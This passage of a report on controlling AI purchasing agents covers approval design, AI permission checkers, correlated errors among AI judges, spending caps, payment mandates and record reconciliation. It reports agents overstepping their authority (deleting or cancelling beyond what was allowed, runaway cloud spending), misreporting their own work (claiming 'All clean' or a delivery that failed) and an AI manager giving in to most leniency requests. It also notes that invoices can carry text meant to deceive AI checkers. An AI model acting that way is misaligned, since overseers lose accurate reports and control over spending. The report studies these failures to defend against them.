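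Reversibility matters because the firm loses only some time on a mistake it can undo. Claude Code's auto mode works partly on this principle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't check edits to files inside a project, since programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Payments are harder to sort this way. A shop may take back unopened batteries within 14 days, but a bank transfer usually comes back only if the recipient cooperates, and some of Revlon's lenders refused to return money that Citibank had sent them by mistake.

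The running total is the only one of the four rules that can find an error when each payment is correct by itself. The agent that bought a $45 carton of gloves every day spent $450, but no single order came near $500. If the firm holds an order whenever the month's spending on one item passes $200, it stops the fifth carton. The approver then needs to see the four earlier orders, because the fifth looks fine by itself. A running total also catches an agent that stays under $500 per order by splitting a $900 order in two.

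The four rules together send the approver 33 wrong payments worth $2,640. The firm recovers its $900 if the approver catches a little over a third of that value. At the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed, it would recover about $360 and lose money. Even good rules for choosing payments therefore don't help if the approver has no way to recognise the bad ones.

### What the approver should see

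On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's software gave the trader too many warnings and a reassuring number. It could instead have shown that $196 billion was more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. It also should have stopped when it couldn't find the index price. One of the 711 warnings concerned the basket's total value, but because of the missing data it read only that the total "cannot be found".

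A request for the scanner batteries could look like this.

| What the request contains | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Twelve batteries for $480, from a supplier the firm has not used before | The order |
| These batteries fit a scanner that the firm threw out last year | The firm's equipment list |
| The firm last paid $38 each for scanner batteries | The firm's ledger |
| This is the third battery order this month, and the total is now $1,130 | The bank's list of payments |
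| The supplier accepts returns for 14 days | The supplier's terms |
| The agent assumed that the fault report was about the old scanner | The agent |

The second line shows the mistake, and the agent couldn't have written it without noticing the mistake itself. A request containing only the agent's account would repeat the misreading and look consistent. The last line is still useful because a stated assumption is easier to challenge than a finished order, though in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study a list of assumptions mostly saved time.

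The request should also go to someone who knows about the purchase. The warehouse supervisor would reject these batteries within seconds, while a finance manager might review the request carefully for five minutes and still approve it.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is probably right, but a programmer may also reject a safe plan because it is clumsy, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

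There are still good reasons to expect supervisors to think more about a plan than about a single payment. They see the plan before the agent has done the work, so rejecting it wastes little. A plan also states a purpose, and many spending errors are mistakes about purpose. A supervisor who sees only "Pay $480 to this supplier" can't tell what the money is for, but anyone who knows that the old scanners are gone would see the mistake in "Buy replacement batteries for the old scanners, up to $600 a month, until all of them work."

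Approving a plan doesn't check the payments that follow from it. After the supervisor approves batteries for the right scanners, the agent may still order 120 instead of 12, or pay the same invoice twice. The supervisor also can't spot a wrong bank account when approving the plan, because nobody has sent an invoice yet. Something still has to compare each payment with the plan. Software suits this job, because a person would be back to making 12,000 checks a month.

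### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic tried automated approval in its office shop by appointing an AI manager, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving so many discounts and free items. The manager set sales targets, and under its rules, all financial decisions needed its approval.

Anthropic reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it granted about eight times as many, or at least 800. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which costs the shop the full price of an item.

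Suppose that each month a shop gives 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10. If discounts fall by 80%, it saves $160. If refunds triple, it pays out another $200. The owner would see a large improvement in the figure the manager was supposed to fix, but the shop would be $40 a month worse off.

The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. On some nights the manager and the shopkeeper chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared some of its weaknesses, including the eagerness to please that had caused the discounts. These were Claude models from 2025, and a current model might well be firmer.

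Anthropic helped the shopkeeper more by making it look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer's request. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic.

### Whether a different model makes different mistakes

The manager may have failed because it was the same model as the shopkeeper. Researchers have tested several times whether it helps to buy the agent from one company and its checker from another, and the results have been discouraging.

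Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, given to 71 models, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. When one model graded another, it tended to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer too.

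A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The number of independent opinions in a panel is roughly

independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have done that less than once. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

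People often disagree about such sentences, so the models might share a reasonable minority opinion. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, got a similar figure, with 21 AI judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlation averaged 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In this study, the panel did outperform every one of its members.

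Lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean many fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, and wrote out how often both accept a false one:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and r is again the correlation. The first term is the overlap expected if the models erred independently, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the verdicts, it was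 higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

Suppose the example firm runs two AI checkers, each of which misses 20% of wrong payments, and holds a payment if either objects. If their errors were independent, 2.4 of the 60 wrong payments would get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 5.9 get past. Buying the second checker from another company lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the number missed to 4.9. Buying a second checker from the same company that misses only 10% lowers the number missed to 3.8. The firm should therefore consider how accurate a checker is before considering who made it.

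Gorbett and colleagues' models judged fixed claims independently. A checker that reads another model's work may share even more of that model's errors, because it starts from the other model's account of the facts.

### Why the classifier did better than the manager

Anthropic's classifier and the AI manager both run on Claude models, so model family can't explain why the classifier caught 89% of dangerous commands while the manager gave in to most requests. The difference probably has more to do with how Anthropic set up the two jobs.

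The manager had to raise revenue, keep customers reasonably happy and control the shopkeeper. It also talked with the shopkeeper and could hear why each customer deserved a refund. The classifier only decides whether to block each action. It follows a fixed procedure, checking the action against more than twenty default rules and then considering whether the user authorised it. Anthropic also removes the agent's justifications, leaving the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent can't argue for its actions. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of agents that overstep.

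Anthropic also measured success differently in the two cases. Every command in the experiment with 1,053 testers was clearly dangerous, so there was a right answer. Nobody knows how many of the 800 requests in the shop the manager should have refused, because some of those customers may have deserved a refund.

A checker built for a narrow job is easier to test and harder to persuade than a general language model, but it may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised decision models with general language models as graders. The general models also made nearly all the confident errors that one of the specialised models made.

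### A checker that doesn't know the rules

The classifier did much worse when an action wasn't obviously dangerous but the user hadn't authorised it. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude Code had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

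*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger gap. It tested three coding agents on 128 tasks such as deleting old files, restarting services and cancelling jobs. Some requests left it unclear which files or jobs the agent could touch. When the agents went beyond what the benchmark allowed, their automatic checkers approved between 54% (Claude Code) and 93% of those actions.

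Using a stronger model as the checker didn't help two of the products. For the third, Claude Code, misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which the software treats as a block. Claude Code also blocked many more legitimate actions with the stronger checker.

In 132 of the 143 actions that went too far, the agent broke a rule that was neither in the request nor in anything it had read. For instance, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that other people's files were off limits. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify whose files the agent could touch and where, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

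| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, with the rule | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The first column differs from the original results because the checkers didn't always give the same verdict twice. Claude Code's missed 13 of 24 actions the first time and 16 when it judged them again.)

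When the agents themselves received the rules and repeated all the tasks, none of them tried to exceed its authority. Written rules may therefore be the cheapest improvement a firm could make, although Yang and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answers, so the rules were complete and correct. A real firm will forget some. The people who used to do the buying know its unwritten rules, which is one more reason to ask them while they still work there.

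An approved plan can supply many of these rules. If the warehouse supervisor approves "batteries for the current scanners, up to $600 this month, from two named suppliers", the checker can compare each order with those terms. It can block the batteries for the old scanner without knowing anything about warehouses, as long as it can find out which scanner they fit.

That last condition is hard to meet, because a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and a payment may contain only an invoice number. Checkers that had the rules but couldn't see what the agent had looked up missed 60% of wrongly cancelled jobs. When they could see that information, they missed 4%. But Anthropic deliberately hides such information from its classifier, because a web page or an email can contain text written to deceive an AI system. A supplier's invoice can too. The firm could get round this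 by letting the checker look up the order, the price list and the supplier's bank details in the firm's own records, but not read the supplier's emails or the agent's explanations. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on payments.

The firm also has to decide what happens when a payment breaks a rule but looks harmless. *Running Codex safely* explains that OpenAI's checker can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high and the user has sufficiently authorised it. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, this checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorisation but approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible. A spending checker that did the same could approve 1,000 unwanted $48 orders a month.

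### How many payments the checker should hold

When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A spending agent needs a stricter rule, because if its $900 order is blocked, it may try two orders for $450. Sending every blocked payment to a person is safer.

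The number of false alarms then determines the approver's workload. Suppose the example firm's checker catches 80% of wrong payments, about the same rate as Qwen Code's checker once it had the rules. It would hold 48 of the 60 wrong payments, plus some of the 11,940 correct ones.

| Correct payments wrongly held | Requests a month | Hours at five minutes each | Share of requests that are really wrong |
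|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 96 | 8 | 50% |
| 2% | 287 | 24 | 17% |
| 10% | 1,242 | 104 | 4% |
| 30% | 3,630 | 303 | 1% |

Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents, and the 2% rate matches two of Yang and colleagues' checkers with written rules. Without those rules, the three products wrongly blocked 10% to 42% of legitimate actions. At 10%, the approver would need more time than glancing at every payment would take.

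A checker with few false alarms shortens the approver's hours and also makes errors easier to catch, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Only one in 200 of all payments contains an error, compared with one in two or one in six of those a good checker holds, so the approver has a reason to look closely at each held payment.

The 12 wrong payments that the checker allows never reach the approver unless another rule holds them. This is acceptable for most of the firm's purchases, since 12 errors of average size cost $600, but missing one changed bank account could cost more than a year of ordinary mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that users of auto mode review high-stakes changes themselves. The example firm should likewise send every changed account to a person, who phones the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.

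## Set limits and alarms that act before the bill arrives

Some wrong payments will get past both the checker and the approver, so a firm also has to limit how much its agent can lose before anyone notices. The size of the loss depends on how fast the money goes and for how long:

loss = rate of excess spending × (detection delay + time to stop)

The detection delay is the time from when an error starts to when a person or system detects it. Suppose a fault makes the example firm's agent spend $2,000 an hour more than the $830 or so it normally spends.

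| How the firm finds out | Detection delay | Time to stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billing alert, which a clerk reads the next morning | 34 hours | None | $68,000 |
| An alert on the purchases themselves, which a clerk reads after an hour | 65 minutes | 10 minutes | $2,500 |
| An automatic stop | 5 minutes | None | $167 |

The 34-hour figure holds if the billing data is a day old when the alert goes out at 10 p.m., and the clerk reads the alert at 8 a.m. and switches the agent off at once. If the clerk needs three hours to find out how to do that, the firm loses another $6,000.

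An alert only reports spending, while a hard limit stops it automatically. Most firms need both, because a limit low enough to catch every error would also block many ordinary purchases.

### A bill that comes a day late

In May 2026, somebody gave an AI agent a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists, and full access to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers. Lan Tian (2026) documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* gives the costs. The agent decided it needed five machines with 48 processors each, plus other services to keep the scan going if one failed. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, creating duplicates each time. People who discussed the case estimated that a single $5-a-month server could have done the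 work.

The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged $6,531.30 to their card, or roughly $270 an hour. AWS later cut the bill to $1,894. According to chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have rented less, but the account would still have had no spending limit.

When an agent keeps adding machines, its rate of spending rises, so the simple formula underestimates the cost of delay. If every hour an agent adds machines that cost $50 an hour to run, it will have spent $3,900 after 12 hours and $15,000 after 24, so halving the delay from 24 hours to 12 cuts the loss by about three-quarters.

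InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and used them to run AI models, leaving it with a $14,000 charge for one day. This agency, too, discovered the problem from the charge on its card. Attackers caused this charge, but an agent with similar keys could spend money just as quickly.

Cloud cost figures lag behind usage because each service has to measure its own usage, and the billing system then has to collect the measurements, apply the customer's prices and discounts, and add the result to the account. AWS's cost figures can be up to 24 hours old. Its budgeting tool can block further spending automatically, but it uses the same figures, so the block may come hours too late.

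AWS also logs customers' instructions, and an instruction to start a machine or run an AI model appears in the log within minutes. The log doesn't include the eventual cost, so the firm has to decide which instructions should trigger an alert, for example any request for a machine with more than eight processors. In advertising, the equivalent would be an alert whenever the agent creates a campaign or raises a budget.

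Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who described the agency's case, recommends blocking expensive machine types altogether. This lowers the rate in the formula, so the loss stays small even if nobody reads the alerts. InfoQ suggests giving each agent a separate cloud account, so that the ban doesn't affect staff who need large machines.

### $50,000 in under an hour

An accounting agent at an unnamed financial company lost money much faster. *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultants at Mandiant, describes the case, and Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent was resolving discrepancies in the company's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value and its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record without reporting the problem. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 calls to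 paid services and ran up a bill of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions.

Each call cost only about $3.33, too little to trigger any approval threshold. Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, proposes checking each call against a running budget and a limit on the number of calls before it goes out. A limit of 200 calls would have stopped this agent at about $670.

The next table shows how much the available time varies. One row comes from eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026), which reports that attackers with stolen access to AI models have run up charges of more than $100,000 a day.

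| Case | Loss per hour | Loss in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan | $270 | $23 |
| Agency with stolen keys | $580 | $49 |
| Example firm's fault | $2,000 | $167 |
| Stolen AI access in Google's warning | $4,200 | $350 |
| Accounting agent | $50,000 | $4,200 |

A firm can also use the formula in reverse, starting from the loss it could accept. If that is $500, it has 15 minutes to stop an agent that overspends by $2,000 an hour, but only 36 seconds at the accounting agent's rate, which is too short for anyone to read a message and act on it. The firm should plan for the fastest spending that the agent's credentials allow, which may be far above the agent's past rate.

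### What each limit lets through

A cap on each payment is the easiest limit to set, but it doesn't restrict how many payments the agent makes. Under the example firm's $500 threshold, an agent that pays $499 once a minute spends almost $30,000 an hour.

A daily cap limits total spending, but it has to leave room for busy days. The example firm spends $20,000 on an average day and might set the cap at $30,000. If the $2,000-an-hour fault starts at midnight, the agent reaches the cap after about ten and a half hours, having overspent by $21,000. If the cap then resets at midnight, the agent overspends again the next day. An agent that hits a cap should therefore stay stopped until a person restarts it.

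Caps over shorter periods catch faults sooner, but they also stop the agent more often when nothing is wrong. The example firm's agent normally makes about 17 payments an hour, and the fault adds 40 more at $50 each. A rule that stops the agent at five payments in five minutes would catch the fault after about five minutes. But if ordinary payments arrived at random around the clock, they would trip this rule about 120 times a month. A rule that stops it at 40 payments in an hour would almost never trip by chance. If the fault begins on the hour, the agent makes its fortieth payment after about 42 minutes and has by then overspent by $1,400. Real payments bunch together in office hours, so the firm would have to test both rules on its own records.

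A per-task cap limits what the agent can spend on one task, such as $600 for scanner batteries. It doesn't limit total spending if the agent keeps starting new tasks. The agent that bought a $45 carton of gloves every day treated each sensor report as a new task, so each purchase stayed well within any sensible cap.

Single-purpose cards, like the virtual card that Meta's Muse can use, work for one purchase or one seller. They make a stolen card number nearly worthless, but they don't prevent an agent from buying the wrong batteries from an approved seller. They are also weak protection against services that bill later, because the firm still owes $1,488 for the processors that ran all weekend even if the bank declines the card.

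A list of approved payees blocks payment to a stranger with a forged invoice if it records bank accounts as well as names, but it doesn't stop an approved supplier from billing twice. An online marketplace may also be listed as a single payee even though thousands of sellers trade there.

Some faults are easiest to catch by counting failures. Stopping the accounting agent after three failed attempts would have ended its loop after about $10. This would not have helped in the DN42 case, because the agent succeeded in starting more machines each time. The rule should also count failures over an hour, since an occasional success would reset a count of consecutive failures.

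The table compares some of these limits on four of the faults described so far.

| Limit | Ten cartons of gloves | DN42 machines | Accounting agent's loop | Supplier who bills twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per payment | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Approved payees | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Stop after three failures | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
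| Monthly total for each item or supplier | Stops it | Stops it if it counts machines as they start | Stops it if it counts calls as they happen | Stops it once the total is well above normal |

The running total does best, but only if it counts money when the agent commits it. A total that waits for the bill would have missed both computing cases. The payment software should therefore apply this test before each action:

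money spent + money reserved + the most this action can cost ≤ cap

Unlike a $48 order, a rented machine has no maximum cost until the firm sets a time limit. If the agent wants eight processors at $3 an hour each for up to ten hours, the software reserves $240 and switches them off after ten hours. Reserving the money also prevents two copies of the agent from both spending the last $500 under the spending cap.

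### Permission signed in advance

A user who won't be there to approve a purchase can build limits into the permission they give the AI system. Google announced a method for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. The current version is 0.2, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure sign-in, is developing it into a standard.

In one example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100. The agent drafts two permissions, called open mandates. One lists the acceptable items, quantities and shops, and the other covers the budget and payment method. The user reads both on a screen and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. The protocol requires ordinary software, not a language model, to run this screen.

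When the agent finds the shoes, the shop signs the final basket. The agent adds its own signature for that basket and presents it with the user's permission. The shop's software checks the basket against the permitted items and shops, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment against its own limits. Both checks must use fixed program code. If the shop isn't sure it can meet the request, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

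This is stricter than telling an agent in ordinary language what to buy. The quantities must match exactly, so an agent with permission to buy 12 batteries can't buy 120. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also ties each permission to one agent and recommends that the permission expire as soon as the task allows. The sample permission in the documentation lasts an hour.

However, the agent could take the same permission to two shops and buy two pairs of shoes. Each shop would see a genuine signature and a basket within the limits. AP2 forbids an agent from reusing a permission unless the first attempt was rejected, but this relies on the agent obeying, and elsewhere the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The company that supplies the card details is better placed to prevent a double purchase because it sees both requests. A buyer should ask whether the company refuses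 the second one.

The protocol also allows one company to take on several or all of the roles, which may make the checks less independent than they look. Software can only check conditions that somebody has made exact. In another of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the price, but somebody must first turn "near the main stage" into a list of acceptable seats. If the user approves the wrong item, such as batteries for a scanner the firm threw out, every later check will pass.

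### Caps that move, and spending outside them

Sellers enforce many of the caps that buyers rely on. An advertising site enforces an advertiser's budget using its own count of what the adverts cost, and AWS compares a customer's budget with its own delayed spending figures. The seller can also change how the controls work. In 2025, AWS stopped requiring customers to switch on AI models before using them. The agency's chatbot needed only one cheap model and should have cost less than $100, but the stolen keys worked for every model. AWS waived most of the DN42 bill, but a firm would be unwise to rely on getting a waiver.

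Some AI providers automatically raise a customer's spending limit as it builds up a record of paid bills, so a firm that relied on a $1,000 limit in spring may have a $5,000 limit by autumn. Staff may also raise a cap for a busy period and forget to lower it, so temporary increases should expire on their own. The agent must not be able to change the cap either. The accounting agent in Mandiant's report could write to the company's billing databases, and an agent with such access might be able to raise its own limit.

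Finally, the agent may be able to spend money in ways that the cap doesn't cover. Suppose the example firm caps its agent's virtual card at $30,000 a day. The agent may also order goods from suppliers who invoice later, rent computers through the firm's cloud account and run up its own computing costs. None of this spending appears on the card. The firm should list every account, card and key the agent can use, with the most the agent could commit through each in an hour. If the firm can't work out a figure for one of them, it probably has no limit.

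### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented failure of this kind happened in share trading, long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent out faulty orders for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), set out the causes in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

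Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a setting that had once switched on that old code, and it did so again on the eighth server. The old code used to stop sending orders once the customer had enough shares, but Knight had moved the part that did the counting in 2005 and never retested the rest. The server therefore kept buying and selling, and produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

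Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old code. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted on them.

Sending more alerts to the same people would probably not have helped. An alert is more useful if the agent stops when nobody answers. If the example firm's agent stops unless a clerk replies within 15 minutes, an unread alert about the fault costs the firm about $500.

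When trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account used partly for trades the software couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

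People noticed something was wrong almost immediately, and most of the 45 minutes passed between noticing the problem and stopping it. Each minute cost about $10 million on average. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the orders continued. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code on those servers then began sending unwanted orders too.

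One of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit. Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one desk used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

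### Checks before the transaction

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market, and most of it would suit an AI agent that spends money.

| What the rule requires of a broker | What the example firm could do |
|---|---|
| Stop orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset total | Refuse a purchase that would take a supplier, or the whole firm, past its cap |
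| Stop orders with an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period | Refuse batteries at ten times the last price, or a fortieth payment within an hour |
| Stop orders that appear to be duplicates | Refuse a second invoice for the same delivery |
| Keep a written description of the controls and review them at least once a year | Keep the list of caps and payment routes, and test it |
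| Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | Have the finance director sign for them |

A spending limit has to count outstanding orders. Knight Capital's position limits for some of its trading groups did not, so they had the same weakness as a spending cap that takes effect only after the bill arrives.

The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders its software sent out with the orders it received. The software received 212 orders and sent out several million, so comparing the two counts would have shown the fault without any knowledge of share prices. The example firm could compare the number of orders its agent places with the number of requests it receives. This wouldn't catch the glove orders, because the faulty sensor made a new request each day, but it would catch an agent that places ten orders for one request.

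The rule did not protect Knight, which had been subject to it for about a year. In its first review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the trading software malfunctioned. Because of a drafting error, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Citigroup's mistaken order in 2022 is better evidence that such checks can work, because hard blocks stopped more than half of it. The rest got through, so the level at which a block is set matters as much as having one.

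Of the finance leaders in Bain's survey, 30% had full spending limits for agents, but only 17% could enforce a limit automatically. At least 13% therefore had limits they couldn't enforce automatically, much as Knight did with its $2 million account.

### What a stop can damage

Stopping an agent can waste the money it has already spent. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) reports that users of AI services complain about paying for answers that a usage limit cut off. If a research job costs $100 and the agent stops at $90, the firm may have to pay for the whole job again unless the agent saved its progress.

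A stop can also interrupt a purchase halfway. The example firm's agent may have ordered goods that are already on a lorry, and if the stop blocks the invoice too, the firm pays late and may owe a fee. It is safer to block new orders and let payments already due continue through a separate check. For rented computers, the firm has to decide whether the stop should only prevent the agent from renting more or also switch off those already running, which could destroy unsaved work.

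Somebody might even trigger a stop on purpose. If three failed invoices halt all purchasing, a hostile supplier can halt it by sending three bad invoices. A stop that applies to one supplier or one type of purchase does less harm, but the firm still needs a wider stop for faults that spread.

False stops also cost money. At the example firm, an hour without the agent delays about 17 payments. If one payment in 50 can't wait, and each of those costs $150 in late fees or rushed delivery, an average stop costs $50. The rule that stops the agent at five payments in five minutes would then cost $6,000 a month in false stops, twice as much as the firm loses to ordinary errors. Compared with the hourly rule, it saves about $1,230 each time the $2,000-an-hour fault occurs, so it would pay for itself only if the firm had about five such faults a month. To reduce the cost, the firm could have the shorter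 rule hold new orders for ten minutes while someone looks at them, and let only the hourly rule stop the agent completely.

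## Keep records that the spending system does not write

Limits stop an agent that spends too fast, but most wrong payments are of ordinary size and come at an ordinary pace. To find them, a firm has to compare the agent's record of a purchase with a record that somebody else wrote. When the example firm ordered $320 of packing tape, the agent relied on a shipping email and reported eight cases when six had arrived. Its log and dashboard would also show eight, as would its answer if the finance manager asked, because the email was its only source for the number.

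The agent's log is still worth having. A reader could find the ten cartons of gloves in it, because each of those entries is accurate and only the total is odd. But if the agent records something false by mistake, reading the log more carefully won't reveal the error.

### What agents leave out of their reports

The best evidence on agents' reports comes from programming, because the software around a coding agent records each command as the agent runs it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared those records with the agents' final reports in 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. An AI model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of what the agent had done.

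Some of these omissions are harmless, since people don't need to know every file an agent opened. But the reports were no more complete in sessions where a person later had to correct the work, which is more worrying. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan. A purchasing agent that did the same would tend to report the eight cases it meant to buy, even if it had bought a different number.

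Some agent reports are false. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that 10.3% of the user complaints it classified were about agents misreporting their own actions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds. Both figures are shares of known problems, so neither is the chance that a particular report is wrong.

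A report can also draw too strong a conclusion from a true fact. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a program that looks for faults in code, cut the output to one line, and told the user "All clean." The line showed only that the program had checked 236 files and fixed nothing. Similarly, "payment sent" doesn't show that the right supplier has the money.

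Checking only the end result can hide a false report. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes an agent that tried to deliver some audio clips, was refused, and told the user it had delivered them. It later got permission and delivered them by another route. The automatic grader checked only where the clips ended up, so it gave this agent the same score as one that had admitted the failure.

### Paid, delivered and useful

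A firm needs to find out three things about a purchase, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The bank's records can prove that $320 left the account, but they contain no information about the tape the money was meant to buy.

| What the firm wants to know | Evidence that the agent doesn't write |
|---|---|
| Was the money paid as reported? | The list of payments from the bank or card company |
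| Did the goods arrive? | A count by the person who opened the box |
| Did the purchase do any good? | A comparison with what happens without it |

Companies have had methods for checking payments and deliveries since long before computers. To see what these methods can find, suppose one of three things goes wrong with the tape. The supplier might bill the same $320 twice, or charge $46 a case instead of $40, raising the total to $368. Or six cases might arrive while the agent records eight, so the firm pays $80 for tape it never got.

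For **three-way matching**, the software checks the quantity on the order, delivery record and invoice, and the price on the order and invoice, and then allows:

amount to pay = cases received × price on the order

With six cases this gives $240, so the false delivery report costs nothing. This works only if the number of cases comes from the receiving clerk. At the example firm, the clerk now just scans a label printed by the supplier. A better screen would name the item, so that the clerk can recognise a wrong delivery. It would hide the quantity until the clerk has typed in a count, because people who see a number on a screen are likely to type the same number.

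The agent must also be unable to change the order after placing it, or it could change the order price to $46 to match the invoice. If the agent agreed to $46 in the first place, all three documents will match, and the firm can catch the error only by checking the price against another source, such as the supplier's contract or the last purchase.

A second bill for the same six cases matches the order and the delivery as well as the first one did. The software therefore has to mark the cases as paid for, so that nothing is left to pay if they are billed again.

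**Duplicate detection** searches past payments for the same supplier and invoice number. It is easy to run, but it misses a bill resubmitted as 1047-A instead of 1047. A looser rule, such as the same supplier and amount within 30 days, would catch that bill but also flag every regular weekly delivery. The looser rule is most useful for services and subscriptions, where the firm has no delivery to match to a payment.

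For **reconciliation with the bank**, software downloads a list of transactions directly from the bank, through a connection the agent can't write to. It matches each transaction to a ledger entry by account, amount and date, and a person reviews any unmatched entries on either side. This catches a duplicate payment if the agent recorded only one of the two, because the other has no match in the ledger. It misses the duplicate if the agent recorded both as separate purchases. It also misses an overcharge of $368 if the ledger and the bank show the same amount. Firms that use virtual cards also need the card company's list, because the bank may show only one transfer a day to top up the cards.

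**Confirmation from the supplier** means asking for a statement of account, which lists invoices, payments and credits. If the firm owed $320 and paid $640, an honest supplier's statement will show a $320 credit, though a dishonest supplier could send a false one. The request should go to a contact named in the contract, and the reply should go to a person, because an agent that handles both could misread the reply.

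| Check | Second bill for $320 | $46 a case, not $40 | Six cases arrive, agent records eight |
|---|---|---|---|
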